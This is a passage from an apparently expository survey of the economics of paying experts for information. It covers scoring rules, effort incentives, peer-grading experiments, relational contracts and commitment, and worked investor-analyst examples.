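where μ is the prior and r is the posterior. For the thorough check this is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so each unit of the ceiling gives the analyst an incentive of 0.4.

The designer needs to know only the prior to draw this V, and a small mistake about it does little harm. If her estimate is off by ε, she loses at most 3ε of the incentive, on a scale where the highest possible incentive is 1/2. If she has no idea of the prior, she can fall back on the quadratic rule, which Li and colleagues prove guarantees at least 1/32 of what the best single rule could guarantee in that position. (A factor of 32 is rather a lot to give away, but it doesn't grow as the available information gets weaker.)

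Papireddygari and Waggoner drop the ceiling and look for the smallest average payment that buys a given study, with no payment below zero. With two states and one study on offer, the best curve is the same V, scaled so that the agent's gain from the study just covers its cost. With more states, the curve becomes a cone with flat sides and a sharp tip, and they give an explicit formula for it as the highest of several simple bets. Li and colleagues report that Zermeño had already shown in 2011 that a V minimises the average payment when there are two states. Osband's best rule was quadratic, which they attribute to his restrictions on the rules the principal could use.

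Requiring payments to be non-negative can also make the contract very coarse when the expert has his own opinion before he starts. In *Brave New Data*, the expert reports that opinion and then searches for evidence. His prior expertise and the search create opposing incentives over where to look, and the best contract pays the same bonus for a discovery after different initial reports.

### Many possible answers

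Even when there are more than two states, the investor may not need to pay for near misses. Shao and Fang (2025), in *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, study a model where the agent either discovers the true state or learns nothing, and more effort raises his chance of discovering it. He reports a single state, and the principal later sees the truth. They find that as long as a correct report is the most useful one to her, some contract that pays only for correct reports is at least as good as any other.

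They prove it by transforming an arbitrary contract in three steps:

1. Set to zero the payments for reports that the agent never makes.
2. For each state, move the highest payment to the correct report, and cancel what the agent could earn from a wrong guess.
3. If the agent's favourite guess is not the one the principal would prefer, adjust those two bonuses so that he switches.

None of these steps makes the principal worse off. In this model, an agent who has found the truth has no need to report anything else, so paying for a wrong answer only rewards him for not finding the truth.

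This makes the best contract much easier to compute. The agent's behaviour depends on his effort, what he reports after each discovery, and his fallback report, the guess he makes when he finds nothing. With three effort levels and ten states, there are 300 billion combinations. But if the principal pays only for correct reports, the agent always reports his discoveries truthfully, so the principal has to consider only the effort level and the fallback report. Shao and Fang solve one linear program for each of these 30 pairs and keep the most profitable contract.

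The analyst fits this model if the thorough check finds the truth 80% of the time and leaves him guessing otherwise, since he is then right 90% of the time. The quick check finds the truth 40% of the time. Suppose he guesses "success" whenever he doesn't find the truth. He then collects the bonus for success whether or not he finds the truth, so only the bonus for failure, y, gives him a reason to work. The thorough check raises his chance of finding the truth by 0.4, and half of all projects fail, so y must satisfy 0.4 × 0.5 × y ≥ 5, or y ≥ 25. The bonus for success must be just as large, or he would guess "failure" instead. The average payment is again 22.5.

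### Forecasting a number

If the unknown is a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, the principal can't reasonably require an exact match. Wu considers an agent who sees the true number plus an error, and who can pay to shrink the error. The principal has a fixed budget that she can't use for anything else, and she wants the most precise forecast it can buy. Wu shows that for most standard error distributions, including the normal, the principal should pay the whole budget if the forecast is within a set distance of the truth, and nothing otherwise.

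To see why, we can replace a rule that pays less as the error grows with a single prize, paid only when the error is below a cutoff. We choose the cutoff so that the agent's average pay at his current precision stays the same. The new rule pays more for small errors and less for large ones. Greater precision makes small errors more likely relative to large ones, so the agent gains more from it than he did under the old rule.

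The exact condition uses an elasticity that measures how quickly large errors become rare, η(x) = −x φ′(x)/φ(x), where φ is the density of the error before the agent scales it down. For the normal distribution, η(x) = x². A single prize is best for every possible cost function if and only if the elasticity never falls once it has risen above 1. Wu also constructs an error distribution that violates this condition. For some cost functions, the principal then does better to withhold the prize for some moderate errors and pay it for some larger ones.

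If the agent's error is normally distributed, the best cutoff is one standard deviation of that error, so he wins about 68% of the time. If he would turn down such a narrow target, the principal widens it until he is just willing to accept.

Suppose the prize is 100 and the forecaster's cost is 48.4 divided by the standard deviation of his error in degrees. With a target of ±1 degree, he chooses a standard deviation of 1 degree. With an easier target of ±2 degrees, he lets it rise to about 1.3, because he will probably win anyway. With a target of ±0.5 degrees, he doesn't try. So a principal who sets a very strict target to get accurate forecasts may get no effort.

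Wu's main result assumes that unspent money is worthless to the principal. If she values it and the agent is risk neutral, a single prize is best under a slightly different condition, which normally distributed errors also satisfy.

### An agent who can choose any study

So far, the analyst could choose between only two checks. Whitmeyer and Zhang let the agent choose any study, with a cost that depends on how far his beliefs end up from the prior. This gives the principal much less freedom. In each state, the study she wants determines exactly how much her pay must differ between any two reports. If a difference were slightly off, the agent would adjust his study a little to take advantage of it. She can choose only the overall level of pay in each state. If the agent has limited liability and a poor alternative job, she sets the lowest payment in each state to zero.

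Suppose the analyst can reach any accuracy q at a cost of 43.75 × (q − 1/2)². The thorough check still costs 7, and 70% accuracy costs 1.75, so his costs are much the same as before. But at 90% accuracy, one more percentage point costs him about 0.35 and raises his expected pay by 1% of the match bonus, so the investor needs a bonus of 35 to stop him from choosing a slightly lower accuracy. Her average payment rises from 22.5 to 31.5, and her profit falls from 17.5 to 8.5.

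She would do a little better by accepting less accuracy. At a bonus of about 28.1, he chooses 82% accuracy and she makes 9.0. If she could watch him work, she would pay 10.9 for complete certainty and keep 39.1. The three-option example therefore understates how hard the problem is when the agent can cut his effort in small steps.

### Paying for many answers at once

A student who grades an essay may have to judge it on ten criteria. Li and colleagues show that scoring his judgment on each criterion separately and averaging the scores can give him a very poor incentive.

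Suppose there are n yes-or-no criteria, each equally likely to go either way, and the maximum score is 1. If the student reads the essay, he has a 1/n chance of learning the answer to each criterion, independently of the others. When the teacher averages the scores, each criterion contributes at most 1/n. Learning one answer raises his chance of getting it right from 1/2 to 1, which adds 1/(2n) to his expected score. He learns one answer on average, so reading the essay raises his expected score by only 1/(2n).

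Suppose instead that he picks one criterion after reading and the teacher scores only that one. If he has learned at least one answer, he picks a criterion whose answer he knows and scores 1. Otherwise he guesses and scores 1/2 on average. Reading raises his expected score by half the probability that he learns at least one answer, or 1/2 × (1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ), which never falls below 0.31.

| Criteria | Value of reading, average of separate scores | Value of reading, student picks the criterion |
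|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.32 |

Averaging wastes most of the available score on criteria the student has learned nothing about, while letting him choose the criterion puts the whole score on something he knows. Li and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal when the posteriors are spread symmetrically around the prior, and always achieves at least 1/8 of the best possible incentive. The student needs to report only which criterion he picked and his estimate for it.

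The teacher has to adjust the scores for how common each answer is, or students would always pick a criterion that nearly every essay meets. If 90% of essays meet a criterion, a student who is sure that this one doesn't gains 0.5 over guessing, while a student who is sure that it does gains only about 0.06. The rule rewards students for spotting rare mistakes. It also requires the teacher to know the right answer on whichever criterion a student picks. If she marks one randomly chosen criterion to save time, the student's expected score is again an average across criteria, since each of the n criteria counts with probability 1/n.

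Scoring one chosen criterion works if reading the essay is a single decision, but it works badly if each answer takes separate effort, because the student can work out one answer and ignore the rest. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) gives rules for this case. One pays a fixed prize if the student gets more than a certain number of answers right. Another adds up the separate scores, subtracts a fixed amount and caps the result, so the student earns nothing until he has done reasonably well.

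Suppose the agent faces ten questions, each with two equally likely answers. He can settle each one for certain at a cost c, and the most he can earn is B. If each correct answer pays B/10, settling a question instead of guessing raises his expected pay by B/20, so he works only if c is at most B/20. If he gets B for ten correct answers and nothing otherwise, he is willing to settle all ten at almost B/10 each, because guessing all ten would succeed only once in 1,024 attempts and leaving even one to chance would halve his expected pay. The same maximum payment therefore buys nearly twice as much effort per question, provided his research is perfectly reliable. If he were right 90% of the time on each question, he would get all ten right only 35% of the time, so the principal would need to accept fewer than ten correct answers.

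### Tests on real graders

Li and colleagues' application to peer grading is theoretical. The experiments with real students test the simpler idea that students grade better when someone checks their marks against an instructor's.

*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2016) reports on CrowdGrader, a tool that students use to grade each other's work. In classes of at least 50 students in early 2015, 24.3% of graders gave the maximum grade to everything they reviewed, across 93 assignments with 8,190 submissions. The tool then let instructors and teaching assistants grade submissions too. In the 31 assignments where they did so, with 3,781 submissions, the share fell to 11.3%.

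When instructors reviewed the top grades in the later group, their own grade was within 5% of the student's in 62.7% of cases and within 10% in 73.3%. The study concludes that collusion to give undeserved top grades had effectively stopped. That seems too strong, because more than a quarter of the top grades were still over 10% away from the instructor's. The comparison also wasn't randomised, so instructors who chose to use the option may have differed from the others in ways that affected how their students graded.

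Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath (2018), in *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading*, tested a mechanism called TRUPEQA in a classroom. The instructor grades a fixed number of scripts to find out how accurately each student grades. The mechanism then uses this to correct the final grades, and penalises students who grade badly on purpose. The final grades were closer to the true ones than under the method that popular online courses use. Some of that improvement could come from the correction itself, even if the students didn't grade any more carefully.

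Written reviews are harder to score than numbers. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) fits a proper scoring rule for peer reviews to scores from either instructors or a language model. Reviewers could game either set of raw scores by guessing or by adding irrelevant remarks, and the proper rule is meant to prevent this. The model's scores correlated at 0.554 with the instructors', accounting for only about 31% of the variation. The paper treats this as high enough for the model to stand in for the instructor. But this agreement is not evidence that students would read more carefully if their marks depended on the scores.

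## Committing to pay

The prices so far are based on the investor paying what she owes. But the bonus falls due after she has read the report, made her decision and seen the outcome, so she gains nothing by paying the analyst. If nobody can make her pay, she saves 25 by refusing.

The analyst can foresee this. If she will refuse to pay no matter what he does, he would lose 7 on the thorough check or 2 on the quick one, so he makes neither. She then learns nothing from his report, and with an even prior she earns 0 whether she invests or stays out, down from 17.5. The analyst also loses his rent of 15.5, so both would welcome a way for her to commit to paying.

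Paying the agent in advance would turn the bonus into a flat fee, so the principal has to promise the bonus now and pay it later. Her promise covers only the payment. Krishna and Morgan (2008), in *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, also study a principal who can commit to pay for advice but keeps the decision for herself. Whether she should also commit to how she will decide is a separate question.

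### Promises backed by future work

Suppose the investor has a new project in every period, no court will enforce the bonus, and one refusal ends all future work. Let δ be her discount factor, the value to her today of earning 1 on the next project. It allows both for interest and for the chance that there won't be a next project. Refusing saves her 25 now and costs her 17.5 on every later project, so she pays as long as

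25 ≤ 17.5 × δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 25 / 42.5, or about 0.59.

With one project a year and interest at 5%, the promise is credible if each project has at least a 62% chance of leading to another. An investor who uses the same analyst regularly can meet that condition fairly easily, but a house buyer who will probably never need the inspector again can't make such a promise credible.

For any payment rule, the threshold equals the largest payment she might owe divided by the sum of that payment and her profit per project.

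| What she promises | Largest payment | Profit per project | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match bonus for the quick check | 10 | 13 | 0.43 |
| Match bonus for the thorough check | 25 | 17.5 | 0.59 |
| Best match bonus when he can choose any accuracy | 28.1 | 9.0 | 0.76 |
| Quadratic rule for the thorough check | 43.3 | 0.2 | above 0.99 |

Between 0.43 and 0.59, the investor can credibly buy only the quick check, although she would make more from the thorough one. Levin (2003), in *Relational incentive contracts*, finds more generally that having to enforce a contract themselves restricts how much pay the parties can agree on, because the principal can credibly promise only so much, and this limits the incentives she can give. If the investor can only promise to pay, she should also split the bonuses evenly. A binding contract would let her pay 31 for correctly predicting one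 outcome and 19 for the other, but without one, a bonus of 31 would raise the threshold to 0.64.

If the analyst has some money, he can make her promise easier to believe by paying her the fee of 15.5 before each project. She then has 33 per project to lose by refusing, and the threshold falls to 0.43, but he has to trust her with the fee.

The calculation holds only if the analyst never comes back. If he stays away for only one project, she loses at most 17.5 and saves 25, so she refuses however patient she is. If he stays away for two, she pays only if δ is at least 0.80. But a long boycott costs him 15.5 a project, and after a while both would gain by starting again. A known end date rules out payment on every project. If both know that the tenth project is the last, she will refuse to pay for it, so he won't work on it. She then has nothing to lose by refusing on the ninth, and the same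 reasoning applies back to the first.

The promise can also fail to motivate the analyst even if the investor has never broken it. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, describes how workers at Eastman Kodak grew worried about restructuring and a possible takeover, and the company had to guarantee severance pay in a formal plan. In the example, if the analyst hears that the investor may sell her business, another project seems less likely, and the analyst may stop working even though the investor has paid every bonus so far. Halac also describes firms that did renege, including First Boston and Goldman Sachs, which unexpectedly cut discretionary year-end bonuses.

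### Escrow, outside scorers and reputation

The investor could put the 25 in escrow, where a third party holds it and releases it under agreed conditions. This requires her to have the cash at the start, and it stops her from simply keeping it. She still has a reason to dispute the outcome, because she gets the money back if the analyst was wrong. If she agrees that a forfeited bonus goes to charity, she no longer gains by calling a correct report wrong, but she spends 25 on every project instead of 22.5 on average, so her profit falls to 15.

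If she employs several analysts, the forfeited money could go to the others. Firms call this a bonus pool. The total is fixed, and the principal decides only who gets it. Baldenius and Glover compare such pools with separate informal promises, which the agents enforce by threatening to quit. Agents in a pool may collude, and preventing this can be particularly expensive when they expect to work together for a long time.

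An outside scorer can decide whether the report was right. He must be able to see the outcome, and neither side should be able to bribe him, since his verdict is worth up to 25 to each of them. Someone must also enforce the verdict. *Stackelberg games with the third party* (2024) studies a leader who would secretly depart from the strategy she announced, and adds a third party who deters her with punishments. To deter the investor from refusing to pay, the expected punishment has to be at least 25, so if the third party notices only half of her refusals, the fine has to be at least 50.

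Courts are a weaker version of this, but even an unreliable one helps. In a working paper, Kvaloy and Olsen (2012) let the parties spend money on a more careful contract, which raises the chance that a court can verify the quality of the work. They find that an explicit contract is valuable even when the parties would keep to their agreement anyway, because it changes what a party gains by breaking the agreement. Ignoring legal costs, if a court would make the investor pay half the time, refusing saves her only 12.5 on average, and the discount factor she needs falls from 0.59 to 0.42.

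Reputation can commit an investor to paying even if she uses a different analyst each time, because refusing to pay one analyst would lead all of them to boycott her. For this to work, future analysts must hear about the refusal and be able to distinguish it from a fair verdict that the report was wrong. If she can easily find an analyst who hasn't heard, she loses nothing by refusing.

### When the agent can't see the terms clearly

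A binding promise affects the agent only through what he knows about it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the leader loses her advantage if the follower sees her move with even slight noise.

Suppose the investor signs a binding contract, but the analyst has a 1% chance of misreading a bonus of 25 as 0, or 0 as 25. If he is certain that she offers 25, then when he reads 0 he will assume he misread it and make the thorough check anyway. But then she can offer 0 and still get the check. A certain offer of 25 therefore can't be an equilibrium, and in the only equilibrium without randomisation, she offers nothing and he does nothing. Her profit is 0 again, even though the contract is binding.

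According to *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026), Bagwell's result covers games with finitely many moves and signals, in which the follower might receive the same set of signals after every move. The last condition matters because if an analyst could never misread an offer of 25 as 0, he would know from a reading of 0 that she had offered less, and he would stop work. *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information* (Maggi, 1999) gives a version for leaders who choose from a continuous range.

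Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomisation. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the equilibrium with perfect observation. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give a simple version in which each player has two choices. The leader earns 4.80 German marks if she commits and the follower goes along, and 3.20 in the equilibrium without commitment. With 1% noise, the leader in the mixed equilibrium commits 99% of the time, defects otherwise, and earns about 4.78. When the follower gets a signal that she has defected, the signal is equally likely to be right or wrong, so he is willing to go along about half the time. Because she occasionally defects, he has a reason to take the signal into account, which makes it worthwhile for her to commit.

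Huck and Müller then had 120 economics students play the game for five rounds, with a new partner each time. In the last round, 14 of 20 leaders committed when there was no noise, 19 of 20 with 1% noise, and 14 of 20 with 10% noise. Followers who received the signal for commitment ignored it in only 16 of 212 cases, and leaders learned to rely on followers trusting the signal. The experiment was small and offered only two moves, but it is fairly strong evidence that a little noise does not destroy commitment in practice.

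The theoretical results are less encouraging. Schlag and Oechsler, in *Loss of Commitment?*, find that only one of the several learning processes they examine reliably leads players of Bagwell's game to the commitment outcome. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, finds that mixed equilibria no longer come close to that outcome when the leader must buy an input from a supplier who sets the price. *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of looking at the leader's move is as bad as not seeing it at all. An analyst who is sure of the terms won't spend an afternoon reading the contract, and an investor who knows this can change the terms. The same paper finds, however, that commitment regains its value if players make some mistakes.

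Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, seem to give the best practical answer. Commitment loses its value only if the follower is so certain of the leader's move that he has no use for evidence about it, and real people are rarely that certain. They also study a follower who sees the move perfectly with probability p and otherwise not at all. In their example, the leader still commits if p is at least 3/4.

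The same approach works for the analyst. Suppose he reads the contract with probability p and otherwise assumes that it offers the usual 25. If the investor offers a bonus of 10 instead, she keeps 13 when he reads the contract and makes the quick check, and 31 when he doesn't read it and makes the thorough check. Her average is 13p + 31(1 − p), which exceeds 17.5 unless p is at least 0.75. (The match with the earlier 3/4 is a coincidence.) So she needs an analyst who usually reads the terms, and she benefits from keeping them short.

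### When the agent half believes them

The analyst may understand the terms and still doubt that the principal will pay. In another working paper, Kvaloy and Olsen (2012) assume that no court will enforce the contract, but that the principal feels morally or socially bound to honour it with some probability v.

A promised bonus of 25 is then worth only 25v to the analyst. Since 25 is just enough to buy the thorough check, any doubt leads him to make the quick check instead, and if v is below 0.4 he does nothing. Suppose the investor is honest but the analyst believes v is 0.8. At a bonus of 25, she pays 17.5 on average for a quick check worth 20 and keeps only 2.5. To get the thorough check, she must offer 31.25, which leaves her with 11.9. His distrust costs her 5.6 per project. A larger bonus also gives her more reason to refuse to pay it, and without a court she would now need a discount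 factor of 0.72 to keep her word. An analyst who understands this may trust the larger promise less.

Doubts about how the investor will judge the outcome can do more damage. If she stays out of a project, the analyst may never find out whether it would have failed. Suppose he expects her to pay when he correctly predicts success, but always to find an excuse not to pay when he correctly predicts failure. He then earns 12.5 by recommending every project without looking, and only 4.25 by making the thorough check and reporting honestly. She thinks she has offered a match bonus, but he responds as though it were a share of the gains. To prevent this, she can specify before he starts what counts as success, when it will be judged, which records will be used, and who decides if they are unclear.

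### When commitment adds nothing

Some economists have found conditions under which a principal does just as well without commitment, which seems to contradict the collapse to 0. Hancart (2025) gives a general condition in *The (No) Value of Commitment*.

Let α be the principal's terms, σ the agent's strategy and v(α, σ) her payoff. V(α) is the most she can get from terms α, given that the agent chooses one of his best replies to them. She gains nothing from commitment if there are optimal terms α\* and a best reply σ\*, giving her the payoff V(α\*), such that

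v(α\*, σ\*) ≥ v(α, σ\*) for every α she could choose.

"No commitment" means that her terms must be a best reply to the agent's strategy, as if the two had moved at the same time. She then has no reason to change the terms, even though she could.

Hancart proves that this is so whenever she has what he calls stable preferred strategies. For all terms close enough to α\*, the agent must still have a best reply that would give her the payoff V(α\*) if she played α\*. If the agent has finitely many strategies, it is enough that V is continuous at α\*, so that a tiny change in the terms changes her payoff only a little. (He also assumes that her payoff is concave in the terms and linear in the agent's probabilities.)

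The analyst example fails this test. The best match bonus is 25, at which the investor makes 17.5. At 24.99, the analyst switches to the quick check and the investor makes about 2.5.

Hancart's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that commitment is valuable, and we have to compare the payoffs directly. If the analyst makes the thorough check and reports honestly, the principal gets 17.5 by paying the bonus and 40 by paying nothing. Paying is not a best reply, so the only terms that survive are ones under which she never pays him. He then does no work, and she gets 0. This is the outcome under Hancart's definition for this game.

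Vohra, Espinosa and Ray (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *A Principal-Agent Relationship with No Advantage to Commitment*, under some further conditions, for a principal whose payoff depends only on the agent's payoff and type. Such a principal is indifferent whenever the agent is. The investor, by contrast, much prefers the thorough check when a bonus of 25 leaves the analyst indifferent.

The investor needs to commit even without the cliff. If the analyst can choose any accuracy, a slightly lower bonus lowers his accuracy only slightly, so the investor's profit varies continuously with the bonus. She still makes 9.0 with a binding promise and 0 without one. Hancart's shortcut doesn't apply because the analyst now has infinitely many strategies, and Hancart warns that continuity may not be enough in that case.

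In one of Hancart's examples, commitment adds nothing. An agent can improve his skills and show evidence of his productivity, and the principal decides how much to invest in each of two goods. The agent gives up on improving his skills at the point where she switches from his preferred good to the other, but she is investing nothing in either good at that point, so she loses nothing when he gives up. She also rewards him through a decision that is in her own interest, whereas a bonus is purely a cost to her once the work is done. *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* (Silva, 2020) shows that a well-known group of results in which commitment adds nothing depends on perfectly accurate evidence, and an analyst's check is rarely perfectly accurate.

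### Signs that the agent doesn't believe the terms

The clearest sign is that a larger bonus doesn't increase the analyst's effort, but the investor must know which increases should have an effect. Raising the bonus from 12 to 20 changes nothing even if the analyst trusts her completely, because he makes the quick check at both levels. Raising it from 20 to 30 should move him to the thorough check. She can't see which check he makes, so she has to look at how often he is right, which takes time. Over ten projects, an analyst who makes thorough checks has a 7% chance of being right seven times or fewer, compared with 62% for one who makes quick checks.

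Other signs depend on what he doubts. An analyst who expects her to dispute his warnings will recommend too many projects. One who fears she will soon stop hiring him will do less work as that time approaches, and may ask for more of his pay up front. Even under a strictly proper rule, an analyst who expects no payment may not report his true belief, because he expects to earn the same whatever he reports.

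Weak effort could also mean that the work is harder for him than she thought. To test whether he instead doubts that she will pay, she can keep the bonus the same and put it in escrow with an independent scorer. If he is right more often afterwards, that doubt was at least part of the problem.

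## Committing to how the report will be used

So far the investor has had to commit only to the payment, and not to how she will decide, because she wants to invest after a good report and stay out after a bad one, and she learns the outcome either way. This changes if she learns the outcome only by investing, since her decision then determines whether she can base the payment on the outcome. It also changes if the analyst cares about the decision, since the choices open to him then determine whether he has a reason to study. In both cases she may gain by committing to decisions that she won't want to make when the time comes.

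### A trial after a negative report

Suppose the investor finds out whether the project succeeds only if she invests, as in Gromb and Martimort's model. She can reward the analyst for recommending a project that succeeds. But if he advises against a project and she doesn't invest, nobody learns whether he was right, so she has to pay the same for every negative report.

If she pays nothing for negative reports, he recommends every project. Paying a flat sum for each negative report solves this, but it is expensive. Only the bonus for success now gives him a reason to prefer the thorough check to the quick one. The thorough check raises his chance of collecting the bonus by 0.1 and costs him 5 more, so the bonus must be 50. A bonus that large tempts him to recommend everything unless she pays 19 for each negative report. Her average payment is 0.45 × 50 + 0.5 × 19 = 32, which leaves her with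 8. She could get him to do the quick check with a bonus of 20 and a flat sum of 10, but that also leaves her with 8.

She can do better by committing to invest with a probability of 10% after a negative report, and to pay the analyst 250 if the project then fails. A correct warning then earns him 10% of 250, or 25, on average. If she also pays 25 for a correct recommendation to invest, he faces the same incentives as under the match bonus, and she gets the thorough check for 22.5 on average. Half of all reports are negative, she tries one in ten of those projects, and each trial loses 80 on average, so the trials cost her 4 per project. Her profit is 40 − 22.5 − 4 = 13.5.

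| What she can see and promise | Study | Average payment | Cost of trials | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome always seen, match bonus of 25 | Thorough | 22.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Outcome seen only if she invests, flat sum of 10 | Quick | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| The same, flat sum of 19 | Thorough | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| The same, trial after 10% of negative reports | Thorough | 22.5 | 4 | 13.5 |

When a trial is drawn by lot, the investor would much rather not run it. She expects to lose 80 on the project and has a 90% chance of paying the analyst 250, so the trial costs her 305 on average. Without commitment she would never run one, so the analyst would never be paid for a negative report. He would then recommend every project, and she would ignore his recommendations.

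The analyst can't easily check whether the principal is keeping her word. Even if she ran every trial she owed, he would have a 12% chance of seeing none after twenty negative reports. An independent party should therefore draw the lots. The draw should come after the report is in, because if the analyst knew beforehand which projects she would try, he would study only those.

Running trials less often is cheaper but requires larger payments. If she tries 1% of the rejected projects and pays 2,500 for a correct warning, her profit rises to 17.1, but the analyst has to believe that she will run a trial that costs her 2,330. Each unit of expected bonus she offers for a correct warning saves her 0.5 in flat payments but costs her 40/z in bad investments, where z is what she pays when a tried project fails. So if she can't promise more than 80, she should stick to the flat sum.

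She can also try fewer than 10% of the rejected projects if, as with the ordinary match bonus, she splits the payments unevenly. If she pays 31 for a correct recommendation and an expected 19 for a correct warning, she needs to try only 7.6% of them, and her profit is about 14.5. However, these payments are only just enough to deter the analyst from recommending everything.

A pilot may be more practical than a lottery. Suppose she can try a rejected project at a tenth of its size, and the small version succeeds exactly when the full one would. She runs a pilot after every negative report and pays 25 if it fails. The pilots again cost her 4 per project on average, and her profit is again 13.5. But a single pilot costs her only 30.5 on average, including the bonus, so she will be much less tempted to skip it.

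### Separating the agent's bet from the decision

Zermeño Vallés (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, studies the general version of this problem. The expert is risk neutral, has limited liability and has no personal interest in the decision. The contract is a menu in which each item pairs a decision with a payment scheme. The expert picks an item after his study, and the principal is bound by both parts of it. The trial can also be written as a menu of two items: "invest, and pay 25 on success" and "invest one time in ten, and pay 250 on failure".

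With such menus, the principal should distort her decisions only if some decisions keep the state from being observed. In Zermeño Vallés's first example, an expert advises a gambler on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. Everyone sees who won, whatever the gambler did, so the best contract has the gambler place the bet that is best for him. In the second, an expert advises on a project, and no one observes the state if the project doesn't go ahead. The menu item for staying out must therefore pay the same in both states, which weakens the expert's incentive to study, so the best contract distorts decisions towards going ahead.

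The investor's trial is a distortion of this kind. She needs a lottery because the thorough check has only two results, and investing after every bad one would cost her 80 each time. If the analyst could report many levels of confidence, she could instead lower the chance of success she requires before investing. A project with a 45% chance of success loses only 10 on average, and investing in it lets her pay him according to whether it succeeds.

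Menus are valuable because the belief at which the decision should change may differ from the belief at which the expert's pay should change. Suppose the odds make a bet on the Celtics worthwhile if they have at least a 40% chance of winning, and the gambler and his adviser both start out thinking the chance is 50%. If the adviser's research lowers his estimate to 45%, he should still tell the gambler to back the Celtics, but his own pay should depend on the Lakers winning. According to Zermeño Vallés, the best menu typically includes an option like this. It rewards the adviser for what he has learned without making the gambler's decision worse, even though it looks like a conflict of interest.

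Without a menu of payment schemes, one scheme covers every decision, so the expert can change his bet only by changing what the principal does. It is then almost always worthwhile to distort the principal's decisions somewhat, either towards those that reveal the state or even towards those that hide it.

In the thesis, Zermeño Vallés also gives conditions under which leaving the final decision to either party achieves as much as a contract that fixes it in advance. This is because a binding payment can often have the same effect as a binding decision. In the trial example, the contract could require the investor to pay the analyst 310 if the draw calls for a trial and she refuses. Going ahead costs her 305 on average, so she would choose that over paying 310.

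### Binding the payment when the agent is biased

That clause works because a court can see whether the investor ran the trial. Krishna and Morgan study a principal whose contract is more limited. She can commit to payments that depend on the report and the project she chooses, but not on the state, and she isn't bound to choose any particular project. The agent already knows the state, so she pays him for honesty rather than effort. He might not otherwise report honestly, because he wants a different project than she does. Their example is a store manager who advises headquarters on how large a shop to build, while headquarters makes the decision.

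Suppose the right size to build is θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The principal's loss is the square of the difference between the size built and θ, and the agent's loss is the square of the difference between the size built and θ + 0.1. If he reports θ truthfully, she builds that size, which is 0.1 smaller than he would like. If he exaggerates slightly, he gains 0.2 per unit of exaggeration, so to keep him honest she has to reduce his payment by 0.2 for each unit increase in his report. The cheapest such payment is 0.2 × (1 − θ), which averages 0.1.

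This is a bad bargain for her, because she would lose only 0.083 on average if she ignored him and built a shop of size 0.5. If she let him choose the size and paid him nothing, she would lose 0.01. Krishna and Morgan prove that a contract can buy complete honesty in this way, but that such a contract is never the best one.

The best contract is "bang-bang", meaning that for some states the principal pays enough to get the exact truth, and for the others she makes no attempt to align the agent's interests with hers. She never aligns them partly, because once he tells her the exact state she will build the size she wants, so she has to compensate him for the whole difference between that and his favourite size. If she could also commit to the project, she could promise a size between the two and pay him less. The best contract would then always align their interests only partly. With the states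 and losses in the example, she never pays for imprecise information under either kind of contract.

Letting the agent choose the size also requires commitment. Once he picks 0.7, the principal can infer that θ is 0.6 and will want to overrule him. If the agent expects this, he no longer has a reason to pick the size he wants.

### Removing the safe choice

When the agent's pay can't depend on the outcome, the principal may be able to reward the agent only through the decision itself. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) shows that the principal may then want to forbid some choices, even if she and the agent agree completely about which choice is best given the evidence. They still disagree about how much evidence to collect, because the agent bears the cost of collecting it and ignores the principal's share of the benefit.

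Suppose the agent chooses a, the share of a budget that goes to the first of two programmes. Let x be 1 if the first programme is better and 0 if the second is better, with both equally likely. The principal and the agent each lose 100(a − x)². The agent can run a study that is right 90% of the time, but it costs him 20.

If he is free to choose any number, he compares two options:

- Without the study, he picks 0.5 and loses 25.
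- With the study, he picks 0.9 or 0.1 and loses 9 on average.

The study is worth 16 to him and costs 20, so he doesn't make it, and the principal loses 25. Now suppose she allows only 0 or 1:

- Without the study, he guesses and loses 50 on average.
- With the study, he follows its result and loses 10 on average.

The study is now worth 40 to him, so he does it, and her loss falls from 25 to 10. The quadratic rule and the match bonus differ in the same way. With a free choice, his reward falls with the square of his error, but with only two choices, he is either right or wrong.

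The agent is worse off, because he used to lose 25 and now loses 30, which is 10 plus the cost of the study. If he can refuse the job, the principal has to pay him 5 to compensate, which she can afford because she gains 15 from the restriction.

The principal also doesn't need to restrict the agent to 0 or 1. If she bans only the numbers between 0.3 and 0.7, an uninformed agent picks 0.3 or 0.7 and loses 29. He can still pick 0.1 or 0.9 after a study, so the study is worth 20 to him, which is just enough to make him do it. The principal's loss falls to 9 and the agent's total falls to 29, so both do slightly better than under the stricter rule.

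This only works if the principal commits in advance to not letting the agent pick 0.5, even if he comes back without having done the study. At that point, letting him pick 0.5 would cut both their losses from 29 to 25, so she would want to allow it. But if he expects her to allow it, the study is again worth only 16 to him, and he won't do it.

Removing the middle options makes more sense when a study reveals either the truth or nothing. An agent who has found the truth wants 0 or 1 anyway, so the restriction hurts him only if he has failed to find it. *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (2003), an earlier working paper, finds that the best contract is a choice between extreme options when the study technology is "success enhancing" and payments cannot depend on results.

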